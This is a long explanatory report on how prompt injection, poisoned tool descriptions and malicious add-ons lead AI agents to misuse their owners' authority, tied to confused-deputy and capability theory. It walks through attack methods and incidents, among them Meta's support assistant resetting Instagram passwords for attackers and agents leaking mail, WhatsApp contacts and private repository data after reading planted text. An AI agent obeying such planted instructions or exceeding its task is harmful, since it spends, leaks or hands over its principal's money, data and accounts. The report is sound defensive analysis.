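# How plugins, tools and injected content misuse or widen an AI agent's permissions, and what stops them

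## How AI agents get authority and how outsiders can steer it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that search the web, edit a file, send a message or move money. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. An agent starts with no rights of its own. The principal grants it some, such as a login to a mailbox or the right to spend from an account, and the software records each grant as a permission, a rule that lets a program use a resource or take a kind of action. Outsiders can exploit this authority through text the agent reads while working, or through third-party software its owner connects to it. Either can make the agent use the principal's authority for purposes the principal never chose, and sometimes expand that authority.

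Suppose an assistant can read its owner's mail, send mail and pay invoices. The owner asks it only to summarise today's messages, but one message, from a stranger, tells the assistant to pay the attached invoice. The model only produces text, and the software around it holds the credentials, so whether the invoice gets paid depends on what the two pass to each other.

### The agent loop

That surrounding software is called the harness. It builds the model's input, runs the tool calls and applies the permission rules. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which explains how the company's coding agent works, uses the word in much the same sense. Anthropic's developer page *How tool use works* describes the loop, which runs as follows for the mail assistant.

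1. The harness sends the model the owner's request, together with a list of the available tools and the form of input that each one takes.
2. The model answers with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments: in this case, fetch today's messages.
3. The harness runs the operation on the mail server and collects the messages.
4. The harness adds the messages to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
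5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a finished summary instead of another tool request.

The model never executes anything. It receives the form of each tool and the results that come back, but not the code behind the tool, so the mailbox password and the payment key can stay in the harness or on a tool server, out of the model's input. These credentials are usually secret keys or tokens, strings that prove to a service that the holder may act. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, warns that attackers can steal credentials that organisations leave unchanged for long periods, share between agents or protect badly. A model that never receives a key cannot leak it, but it can still trigger a payment by calling the tool, because the harness will use the key on its behalf.

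In ordinary software a programmer decides in advance when the payment function runs. An agent's sequence of tool calls, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, emerges while it works, from a body of text that includes untrusted material. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice of each action as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

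Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $f$ is the model, $p$ is the user's request, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier actions and their results, and $M_t$ is what the agent has stored from earlier sessions. The stranger's message enters through $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$. The expression doesn't record who wrote each part or what that author had a right to ask for. Siu and colleagues keep that information in a separate graph of which sources may use or influence which others, and someone has to build the mechanism that checks it.

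### Permissions and add-ons

Agents often receive many permissions at once. In one scenario in the joint guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only on the day it deploys the agent. The mail assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it can pay invoices even when its owner wants only a summary. Both arrangements violate least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the authority its present task needs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that nobody can hijack an agent into sending email if it cannot send email.

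An agent gets much of its access through third-party add-ons: plugins, tool servers, and skills (packaged instructions and scripts). Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting tool servers, in November 2024. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), many implementations ask the user to consent before a server gets access to an account and to confirm individual actions, but some cannot record these approvals. The protocol relies on bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, and its core specification does not require them to expire. Users of the MCP server for GitHub, a code-hosting site, grant it blanket access, which can cover both private and public repositories.

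An add-on brings up to three things into the agent, and each calls for a different kind of trust.

A tool's description is the first and most important way for an outsider to steer an agent. The harness loads it into the model's input so that the model can choose among tools. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) explains that the model relies entirely on this description because it cannot see the tool's code. The add-on's author therefore writes text that sits beside the developer's own instructions. The joint guidance adds that models pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) argues that a description can also affect the model before any tool is called, contrary to MCP's promise that a tool can cause harm only when called. Approving each call, however carefully, therefore does not include approving the description.

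The tool's output is also text, and it returns to the model at step 4 of the loop. A malicious add-on can put instructions in that output. A legitimate add-on can also pass on instructions without its maker knowing. For example, a mail connector that works perfectly will deliver the stranger's message word for word.

Some add-ons also include code. MCP servers, for example, can run locally and execute commands or code directly, according to an overview by Beretta, Carlock and Pease for the software company Elastic. Code that runs under the user's account can do whatever the account can do, and it need not pass through the model or the harness's permission rules. Checking the agent's request to a tool also won't reveal that the tool is compromised. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a shopping agent calls an ordering tool with correct arguments, but the compromised tool sends the goods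 to an attacker's address and returns a false confirmation.

### How outside text becomes an instruction

The planted sentence in the stranger's mail is an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction placed in content that an agent reads while doing its task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* credits Greshake and colleagues with the first systematic account of it. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation between owner and agent, only a way to put content somewhere the agent will look. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness, lists documents, web pages, tool responses, plugins, protocol servers, code repositories and other agents as such places.

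Injection differs from jailbreaking, in which someone tries to make a model break its safety policies. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, separate the two and note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. For example, the stranger's message could lead the mail assistant to make a payment, where a chatbot would only write a bad summary.

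SQL injection is an older attack that hides instructions in data. Text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. The established fix is parameterised queries, which set the command in advance so that the database can never treat the input as part of it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such fix, because a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far and has no inherent division between instructions and data. Training and labelling can make a model less likely to obey planted text, but they don't create that division. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, give the same diagnosis under the name "instruction boundary collapse".

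The writer of a web page has the right to decide what the page contains, and a tool's maker may decide what the tool returns. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes an "authority mismatch" when that right to supply content turns into a right to redefine the user's task. For example, a stranger may send an email to an agent's owner, but that doesn't entitle the stranger to spend the owner's money through the agent.

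An agent should not ignore every instruction from outside. Someone who asks an agent to follow a recipe, for example, wants it to set the oven to the temperature in the recipe. Siu and colleagues therefore count a case as an indirect injection only if the instruction behind an action came from a source without authority and the action does not serve the user's task. The planted payment meets both conditions, but the recipe meets only the first.

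Siu and colleagues' combined formula for a secure action allows an instruction from an unauthorised source whenever the action serves the task. This conflicts with their own verdict on a harder case, in which a user asks the agent to order ingredients and the recipe page names a particular payment card. They class the purchase as a violation, since only the user may choose the card, but the formula would allow it. The mail assistant has the same problem when its owner really does ask it to pay an invoice. The amount and the account number have to come from the sender, and a check only on whether paying belongs to the task will accept a fraudulent account number. Per-call authorization, a check outside the model on one concrete action with its actual values, has to verify the account number itself.

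In tool poisoning, an attacker plants an instruction in the description of a tool that an add-on gives the model. *MCP-ITP* (2026) treats this as a special form of indirect injection and credits Beurer-Kellner and Fischer with first revealing how serious it was in MCP. The text enters when the server registers its tools, before the owner has asked for anything. Suppose the mail assistant's owner adds a calendar tool from an unknown maker. A poisoned description could affect how the assistant handles payments even if the owner never opens the calendar and every message that day is harmless. The mistake is trusting a supplier's description of its product as if it were part of the developer's own instructions. According to *MCP-ITP*, injection methods that work well in tool results lose most of their effect when an attacker moves them into descriptions.

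### Three failures of authority

Outsiders can steer an agent through planted text or bad add-ons. The resulting harms differ and need different fixes.

**Existing authority used for the wrong purpose.** The mail assistant pays the stranger's invoice. It had permission to make payments, and the owner could have made this one, so a check only on whether the assistant may pay would not stop it. The fix is to tie permissions to the task, for instance by withholding the payment tool while the assistant summarises mail. David C recommends a more general rule, from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This rule would have stopped the payment, but it would also make it awkward to build an assistant that pays invoices arriving by mail, and paying them is a large part of why people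 would want such an assistant.

**An agent can misuse its authority by acting for someone who lacks that authority.** Suppose an assistant serves a whole office, and a clerk who may read the shared mailbox but may not spend money asks it to pay a supplier. The assistant follows the request, but it wrongly uses its own permission to do something the clerk isn't allowed to do. Siu and colleagues define a confused deputy as an agent that fetches a resource for a user who has no right to it, using the agent's own right of access. In their example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries. A test of whether the action serves the task would pass both requests, so the fix has to be checking the rights of whoever is asking.

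David C and Xu and colleagues use the term more widely, applying it to injection as well, because the stranger, like the clerk, gets a payment that only the assistant had the power to make. This wider use is closer to Norm Hardy's original story about a compiler. Under it, a single planted message can cause both failures at once, because the payment was not part of the owner's task and the party who wanted it had no right to it.

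**Enlarged authority** means that the set of permissions itself grows. The planted message might lead the assistant to raise its own payment limit, or to switch off the confirmation that the harness requires before money leaves the account. The damage then outlasts the task, because the next fraudulent invoice faces weaker checks. The joint guidance tells organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. Add-ons can gain authority too. The NSA warns that a server the user has already approved can often change its functions or its access to data without new approval, so the recorded consent no longer matches what the server does. The fix is to ask the user again when the add-on changes.

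Siu and colleagues imagine a borderline case in which a malicious document leaves a false note in an agent's memory that a certain user has temporary administrator rights. No permission has changed, but the agent later opens databases to that user as if one had. The attack depends on the agent consulting its memory to decide who may do what. If the database checked the user's rights itself, the note would have no effect.

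An agent can also overstep without any outsider involved. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user.

Several kinds of evidence exist on these failures. Access-control theory can explain why a design permits a failure, but not how often it happens. Incident reports establish that something went wrong in a real product, but they give no rates because nobody counts the failed attempts. Measurements of Android apps and browser extensions do give rates. That software obtains permissions in a similar way to agent add-ons, but it has no language model to manipulate. Studies of permission prompts record what people do when software asks them for permission. Audits of agent products show what the defaults allow, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Experiments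 can compare the same attack with and without a defence, but a real attacker would not have to keep to the test conditions.

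## The confused deputy and the theory of access control

Security engineers met this kind of misuse long before AI agents existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable code, destroyed a company's billing records because a customer asked it to write to the wrong file. The compiler had permission to change those records, but the customer did not. Hardy's explanation applies closely to agents, but his remedy applies only in part because it relies on a programmer deciding in advance which authority each step of a program will use.

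### Hardy's compiler

Hardy calls the story "nearly true". It happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was in a directory named SYSX.

1. The compiler let a customer name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. Tymshare's engineers changed the compiler so that it also collected statistics on which language features customers used. It wrote these to a file called STAT, in SYSX.
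3. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a "home files license", a permission to write any file in its own directory.
4. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler held the licence and agreed. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

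The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. According to Hardy, it became wrong when Tymshare added the licence, and someone would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file to notice this in time. An agent's owner runs the same risk with every new tool. If the owner adds a payment tool to a mail assistant, summarising a stranger's message becomes dangerous, even though the assistant summarises the same way as before.

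Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer who ran it lent it their own, and the licence gave it Tymshare's. The compiler was meant to use the licence for writing statistics and the customer's authority for writing debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using for a particular write.

This kind of authority is ambient, meaning that a program holds it all the time and uses it without saying for whom or for what. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares it to a door that opens automatically for anyone entitled to enter, so nobody chooses a key. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting credentials, and the request succeeds or fails.

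### Repairs that fail

Hardy considers the ways the compiler could have checked the file name and rejects each one. Refusing every name outside the customer's directory would block customers with good reasons to send output elsewhere. The programmers could not have written the compiler to refuse names in SYSX, because the directory did not have that name yet, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. Refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and the programmers would have to change the compiler for each new one. David C raises a similar objection to filters that search an agent's input for known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

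Adding rules to the operating system did not work either. Tymshare opened holes in previously secure programs whenever it permitted a new category of access, and broke legitimate programs whenever it added a restriction. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Tymshare then added a system call, a request to the operating system, that let a program "switch hats" by choosing which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler asked to open BILL with the customer's authority, the request would fail. This solved the compiler's problem, but some of Tymshare's applications needed more than two authorities, and authority over things other than files used different mechanisms. Hardy found no obvious way to generalise the call.

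Hardy also asks the reader, as an exercise, to show that access lists do not solve the problem. An access list is attached to a resource and records who may do what to it. Suppose the lists name programs, and Tymshare puts the compiler on the list for STAT but not on the list for BILL. This protects the billing records, but a customer can still name STAT as the debugging file, and the compiler will overwrite the statistics, which Hardy notes also need protection. Customers would also have to put the compiler on the lists for their own output files, and one customer could then name another's file.

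If the lists instead name people, the compiler can write to any file that the customer running it can write to. Every customer must then be on the list for STAT, so any of them can destroy the statistics without using the compiler. Listing pairs, such as "this customer, using the compiler", stops customers from writing to STAT directly, but they can still do it through the compiler.

All these versions fail for the same reason. An access list implements a function

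$$\mathrm{allow}(s, r, o)$$

where $s$ is the subject making the request (a person, a program or a pair of them), $r$ is the resource and $o$ is the operation. When the compiler saves its statistics, $s$ is the compiler running for some customer, $r$ is STAT and $o$ is writing. When that customer names STAT as the debugging file, all three values are the same. The function must therefore give the same answer, and a system that lets the compiler do its job also lets the attack through. The missing fact is whose choice of file the compiler is carrying out.

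Tyler Close argues in *ACLs Don't* (2009) that access lists cannot produce correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two parties, because the necessary information is lost when one party passes a message to another. One of his examples is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. The site recognises the visitor but cannot detect that someone else composed the request.

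### Joining the name to the right

Hardy's solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants its use. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer would give it one for the debugging output file. The compiler would write statistics through Tymshare's capability and debugging output through the customer's. A customer with no right to BILL would have no capability for it to give, and typing the file's name would not let the compiler write to it.

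Unix programs can do something close to this. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides that borrows Hardy's title, suggests having a separate launcher open the debugging file. The launcher then passes the compiler a file descriptor, a handle to the open file that a process cannot obtain by guessing.

Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities differ in how programs refer to resources and how rights change over time. The usual table of permissions, which has a row for each subject and a column for each resource, is a snapshot that omits these differences. An access list is one column of the table, and a subject's list of capabilities is one row. Many security specialists have regarded the two as ways of storing the same facts, a view Miller and colleagues call the equivalence myth. Access lists point from resources to subjects, so programs need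 a separate set of names, such as file names, to request resources, and people can supply a name without having any right to the resource. A capability points from the subject to the resource, so it both identifies the resource and grants the right to use it.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), later proved a version of this difference between access control and capabilities. They wrote a small programming language with two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks a program's rights when it writes to a memory location. Under the capability rules, a program can never obtain a reference it has no right to use. Every program that runs under the capability rules also runs under the access-control rules, but some programs run only under the access-control rules.

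Miller and colleagues also argue that capabilities can be contained and revoked, contrary to two common objections. In the systems they defend, a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach, so capabilities cannot pass between two programs that are kept unconnected. To make a capability revocable, the giver usually hands over a forwarder, a small intermediary that relays requests to the real resource, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. Turning it off also cuts off anyone to whom the recipient passed it. In a forum comment, Kris Kowal, technical lead of a project called Familiar, advises designers to assume that agents share every capability they receive among themselves, and to build in revocation from the start.

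Miller and colleagues admit that capabilities do not make confusion impossible. A program that holds several capabilities and tries each one until a request succeeds can still use the wrong authority. To avoid this, it has to keep track of what each capability is for.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Efforts to limit a program's authority usually start from two older principles, complete mediation and least privilege. Both are among the eight listed in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Complete mediation requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Least privilege limits both programs and users to the privileges they need for the job. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, an online commentary, describes complete mediation as the core of access control today.

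Complete mediation would not have protected Tymshare's records. The operating system did check the request to open BILL, but it allowed the request because it checked only the compiler's permissions. For the same reason, a harness that checks every payment an agent makes provides little protection if it checks only whether the agent may make payments.

Least privilege would have helped more. The compiler needed to write only one file in SYSX, STAT, but its licence covered every file there. Permission to write only STAT would have kept the billing records safe and left only the statistics exposed.

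Some capability advocates think least privilege and the confused deputy are separate issues. In the mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, Alan Karp replies to Miller (2026) that least privilege solves other problems and has nothing to do with confused deputies. By his definition, "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." Karp is right that a program with minimal authority can still misuse it. But the size of the loss depends on how much authority the program has. For Tymshare, losing its statistics would surely have been less serious than losing its billing records.

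Miller and colleagues add that access lists make least privilege hard to achieve. Administrators can keep lists up to date only if the subjects on them are few and stable, so the lists usually name user accounts. A program that needs one file can therefore access everything its user can.

### A formal condition for agents, and the case outside it

Siu and colleagues express the confused deputy as a condition on their graph of permissions. Let $R$ be the set of permitted pairs, so that $(s_1, s_2) \in R$ means that $s_1$ may access $s_2$. An agent is a confused deputy when its action accesses a resource $s_{target}$ and

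$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R.$$

In other words, the agent uses a resource that it may access but its user may not. This happens when the clerk asks a shared office assistant to pay a supplier. One remedy is therefore to let the agent use only the rights that it and its user both hold. IPC Inspection, a proposal for Android phones, applies the same idea to apps by reducing an app's permissions when a less privileged app sends it a request.

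The stranger's invoice does not meet this condition. The user is the mailbox's owner, who is allowed to make payments, so $(s_{user}, s_{target}) \in R$ and the first half of the condition is false. Restricting the assistant to the owner's rights would not prevent the payment, because those rights include it. The stranger lacks the right to make the payment but is not a user of the assistant. Siu and colleagues classify this case as indirect prompt injection instead.

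| | A clerk asks the office assistant to pay | A stranger's message tells the owner's assistant to pay |
|---|---|---|
| May the user pay? | No | Yes |
| May the agent pay? | Yes | Yes |
| Who wrote the instruction? | The clerk, who may not pay | The stranger, who may not pay |
| Result if the agent has only its user's rights | Payment refused | Payment made |
| Result if the agent has only the author's rights | Payment refused | Payment refused |

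Karp's definition covers both columns, since in each case someone without the right picks out what the agent acts on. The formal condition would cover both too if $s_{user}$ were replaced by $s_{author}$, the source of the instruction that led to the action. That source is hard to find. Siu and colleagues define one ideal function that identifies which inputs acted as instructions, and another that traces each input to its origin. They call these functions oracles because they specify what a perfect check would need to know, which real systems can only approximate. An operating system can look up which user started a program, but it has no comparable record of which sentence in a long input led a language model to choose a payment.

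### Whether capabilities work for a model

In Hardy's solution, a programmer writes one line that sends statistics through Tymshare's capability and another that sends debugging output through the customer's. The customer can choose what goes into the second line but can't change which line runs. An agent's choice of authority isn't fixed in code this way. Suppose the harness offers a model two tools, one that pays invoices the owner has approved and one that only queues invoices for approval. Each tool carries its own authority, as in Hardy's solution. But the model chooses between them based on both the owner's request and a stranger's message, and the stranger can write that the owner has already approved the invoice. Miller and colleagues require a program to remember the purpose of each authority, but here the model infers that purpose from text an attacker helped write.

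Rajani and colleagues had already shown that capabilities have this limit in ordinary programs. They count a program as free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every memory location that the attacker wants to change, either the attacker cannot influence the final value or the attacker could have written that value directly. Capabilities prevent attacks in which the attacker tells the deputy where to write, as Hardy's customer did, but not attacks in which the deputy already holds the reference it needs and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. In one example, the deputy copies a value supplied by the attacker into a protected location. In another, the deputy writes either 41 or 42, and the attacker controls only the true-or-false setting that determines which.

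The mail assistant, which already holds the payment tool, is open to both kinds of influence. The stranger can supply the account number, like the copied value, and can also affect whether the assistant pays at all, like the true-or-false setting. Capabilities would rule out every attack in the paper's language if no trusted part of the program ever held a reference worth attacking. For a payment assistant, that restriction would mean removing the payment tool, and Rajani and colleagues concede that it would make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

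Rajani and colleagues propose provenance tracking instead. The system labels every value with the least trusted source that has influenced it, including sources that affected only which branch ran. It then blocks any write of a value with a low label to a protected location. They prove that this prevents every confused-deputy attack in their language. The system also stops some harmless programs, including one with no attacker, because a less trusted location influences a more trusted one.

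A language model makes that drawback much worse. Any part of its input may affect any part of its output, so a cautious system has to give every action the label of the least trusted text the model has read. One email from a stranger would then block every privileged action for the rest of the task. This labeling policy is close to David C's rule of dropping a model's privileges to those of the text's author, and the proof by Rajani and colleagues gives that rule some theoretical support.

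Their language lets programmers make exceptions, called endorsements, where they want to allow outside influence. For example, the compiler's bill should depend on the size of the customer's source code. An owner who confirms an invoice's account number makes a similar exception. The proof does not cover what happens inside an endorsement, so the owner still has to check the number properly.

### The dispute over the remedy

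David C argued in December 2025 that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it has no boundary between instructions and data. He therefore advises designers to accept some risk and limit the damage with ordinary software outside the model. They should assume that an attacker who controls the model's input can do the worst that the connected tools permit. They should also log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker still refining an attack. A language model may be the wrong choice, he says, for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

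Capability advocates reply that this is a reason to use capabilities. The security company Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) points out that an agent connected to several tool servers can use the authority of all of them at once, so text planted in an email can trigger a tool that runs commands. It proposes that agents request capabilities for each task. An agent asked to summarise the first quarter's reports would receive permission to read one folder for a few minutes. If a report contained an instruction to delete files, the agent might try to obey, but the server would refuse because the agent had no capability to delete them.

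The two positions overlap, because the server that refuses the deletion is the sort of non-AI safeguard that David C asks for. Semgrep's proposal works even if the model is completely fooled. It gives strong protection for tasks such as summarising, which need little authority. It does less for an assistant that pays invoices arriving by mail, since that task requires a payment capability. The harness could limit the capability to one supplier's known account and a maximum amount, so that a payment to a stranger's account would fail. But the owner, or software that the owner trusts, has to set those limits before the model reads the invoice. In Semgrep's design the agent makes the request and states its purpose, so an agent that has already read a planted instruction could ask for too much, and only the server's policy could stop it.

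Some recent designs try to restore the fixed program that Hardy's solution needs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents write code in a capability-safe programming language instead of calling tools directly. Google DeepMind's CaMeL also tracks where data came from and calls the tags it attaches "capabilities". Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, objects to that usage in a reply to Karp (2025), in *Capabilities and prompt injection*. He regards the tags as taint tracking, which follows untrusted data through a program, and thinks it could be very valuable against a model that makes innocent mistakes. But he doesn't think it delivers the hard guarantees CaMeL's developers claim, because a fallible model might occasionally write anything that a malicious one would. Stopping malicious code would take something like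 full information-flow control, which rejects too much correct code, though Miller allows that a model could learn to write code that passes the checker.

### How far a proof reaches

A proof about access control covers every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has thought of. If the harness withholds the payment tool while the assistant summarises mail, and the assistant has no other way to move money, then no wording of the stranger's message can cause a payment, however the model works. By contrast, only experiments can support a claim that a model usually ignores planted instructions, and a new attack can overturn that claim.

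The guarantee holds only if the condition "no other way" is true. An add-on's own code, for example, may be able to reach a bank's website without calling the payment tool, and a proof about the harness would not cover that route. Proofs also cover only the harm they define. The theorems of Rajani and colleagues concern unauthorised writing, so a system could satisfy them and still leak the contents of a mailbox.

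A proof also takes the permissions as given. If the owner has allowed the assistant to pay any account up to a limit, a payment to the stranger below that limit complies with the policy, and a system that enforces the policy perfectly will allow it.

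## Incidents in which agents used their own authority for outsiders

In spring 2026 outsiders took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to help them reset other people's passwords. The assistant could already start a reset, so they did not need to change its permissions. Researchers have made ChatGPT, coding assistants and a browser assistant fail in similar ways, in demonstrations with no known victims.

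Some of the cases meet Siu and colleagues' condition and others do not. In some, the agent has rights that the person asking lacks, while in others the agent's user has the right but never asked for the act.

Case reports can show which check was missing in a particular product, but not how common the failure is. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists four published attacks on agents from about ten days in July 2026, but that number measures how much researchers published. Many of the researchers also work for companies that sell security products, which is a reason to doubt their claims about how widespread a problem is or whose product would solve it. There is less reason to doubt their descriptions of how an attack works, because other people can check them.

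### Agents with more rights than the person asking

Meta announced its support assistant in December 2025 to make account recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. Someone locked out of Instagram could ask it in chat for a password reset. The assistant therefore had authority over accounts whose owners it could not see, and an outsider controlled only the text they typed and the email address they gave.

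Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker connected through a location near the target's home town, presumably to look like the owner, and asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which allowed a password reset. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports that the system sent a reset link to the new address rather than a code. In both versions, the system did not properly check that the address belonged to the account's owner.

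Hackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, and said they had also seized short account names with a high resale value. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to April 17, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on May 31. SecurityWeek explains that the true number could be lower, because Meta counted resets that some owners may have made themselves. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that about 34,000 users were affected, roughly 20,000 of whom had their accounts compromised.

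Meta said that the assistant "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared the attack to the way criminals talk human support staff into giving them access. Meta's explanation fits the published method better, since the attacker in the video only had to make a plain request, but the assistant is still relevant.

Hardy's compiler also did what its programmers intended, yet destroyed Tymshare's billing records. In both cases, nothing checked whether the person who supplied a name had a right to the thing it named.

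Meta disabled the tool on the day it found the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected accounts pass a security check. It promised that once the tool returned, it would compare email addresses before any reset. Restricting the assistant to its user's rights would not work here, since a locked-out owner can't log in and looks the same as a stranger. Proof of ownership has to come from something recorded before the lockout, such as the registered email address. An owner who has also lost access to that mailbox will need some other proof. The hackers said their method failed on accounts that used two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login.

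Quarkslab, which sells security audits, reproduced this type of failure in a medical assistant it built for the purpose. A logged-in patient could ask about their own history, but the agent's tool could fetch any patient's record by number. When the patient gave someone else's number, the assistant returned that person's record.

Quarkslab then told the model, in its standing instructions, to open only the logged-in patient's records. The model refused the direct request but complied when the patient supplied a document with a hidden instruction. Quarkslab fixed the problem in the tool by comparing the requested patient number with the identity in the login session. It also suggests a version that accepts no patient number and always fetches the logged-in patient's record, which is safer because the model can't choose whose record to open. The test used a small model from early 2024, so it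 is weak evidence of how well current models resist, but the fix doesn't depend on the model.

### Agents whose users never asked

Checking identity is not enough when the agent uses only rights that the user already has. In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), the engineer Nik Kale imagines a user who asks an agent to summarize a PDF. Hidden text in the file leads the agent to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. The outcome resembles the Instagram case, but here every credential is valid. Kale argues that existing controls establish who is making a request but not whether anyone asked for it.

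Johann Rehberger demonstrated this failure in ChatGPT in May 2023. The user had connected the WebPilot plugin, which read web pages, and the Zapier plugin, which could read the user's email. The outsider controlled only a web page. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes how text on that page led ChatGPT to fetch and summarise the latest email, then send the summary out through WebPilot. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working attack he had seen that took private data through ChatGPT's plugins.

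The user had authorised both plugins, but nothing stopped text returned by one from triggering the other. Zapier responded by requiring an authenticated confirmation. Without authentication, an attacker could have told ChatGPT to click a confirmation link in the chat. Rehberger later pointed out in *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* (Embrace The Red) that reading data was also dangerous, since ChatGPT had several ways to send out what it read. A rule requiring confirmation only before changes would therefore have missed the first half of the attack.

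Two years later, Invariant Labs found the same weakness in agents connected to MCP servers. The company's posts advertise its own scanner and guardrail software. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes two attacks on an agent that could read and send its owner's WhatsApp messages. In the first, the owner had also connected a server controlled by the attacker. That server's tool description led the agent to redirect an outgoing message to the attacker and attach the owner's chat history. The agent never had to call the malicious tool, so isolating the server's code would not have helped. (The server changed its description after the owner approved it, which is a separate failure of consent.)

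In the second attack, the outsider sent the owner a WhatsApp message, and the agent leaked the owner's contacts after reading it. This attack required no malicious server. Invariant Labs had to rewrite its planted text to make it work, and suggests that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent either attack because the agent read the messages with the owner's access.

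The agent asked for confirmation before sending the message. But the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number where the owner might expect a contact's name, and the stolen data was out of view to the right of an innocent greeting. A better check would run outside the model, compare the recipient with the person the owner had named, and block the message if they didn't match.

This case also shows a gap in Kale's proposed remedy. He wants the software around the model to sign a record of the user's request and the operation it calls for, so that a tool can refuse any other operation. This would stop an agent from changing an email address when its user asked for a summary. In the first WhatsApp attack, however, the owner did want to send a message, so the operation would match the record even though the recipient was wrong. To prevent this, the record would also have to include the recipient.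 Kale also proposes splitting sensitive actions into a draft and a separate commitment, with optional human approval, which helps only if the person can see where the message is going.

### Private data in a public repository

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a developer's agent had access to a public repository and to private ones. Anyone could post an issue, such as a bug report, on the public one. When the developer asked the agent to look at the open issues, an issue the attacker had planted led it to read the private repositories and publish what it found in the public one, including the account holder's salary and plans to move to South America. The attack involved no malicious software and no compromised tool. The researchers used a demonstration account and Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model.

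The developer was allowed to read the private files and to publish in the public repository, so each call was within the developer's permissions. The harm came from combining the calls. A check that looks at one call at a time, without knowing where the text came from, could approve every step. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation by default, but Invariant Labs says, without giving a figure, that many users choose to allow all calls.

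Invariant Labs recommends restricting the agent to one repository per session, an ordinary application of least privilege. A rule in the harness can enforce this regardless of what the model does. It would have stopped the leak, but it also blocks legitimate work across two repositories. The company, which offers its own product for this purpose, also argues that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server alone. GitHub (2025) later added a partial defence that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This helps protect credentials, but the scanner would probably miss other private information, such as a salary or a plan to move house.

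### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

Attackers can also fake a request without planting text. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, can use accounts its user is already logged in to. In spring 2026 the security company LayerX reported a flaw in it, known as ClaudeBleed. The assistant accepted instructions from any code running on the claude.ai website without checking who had put it there, so another browser extension could send it arbitrary prompts.

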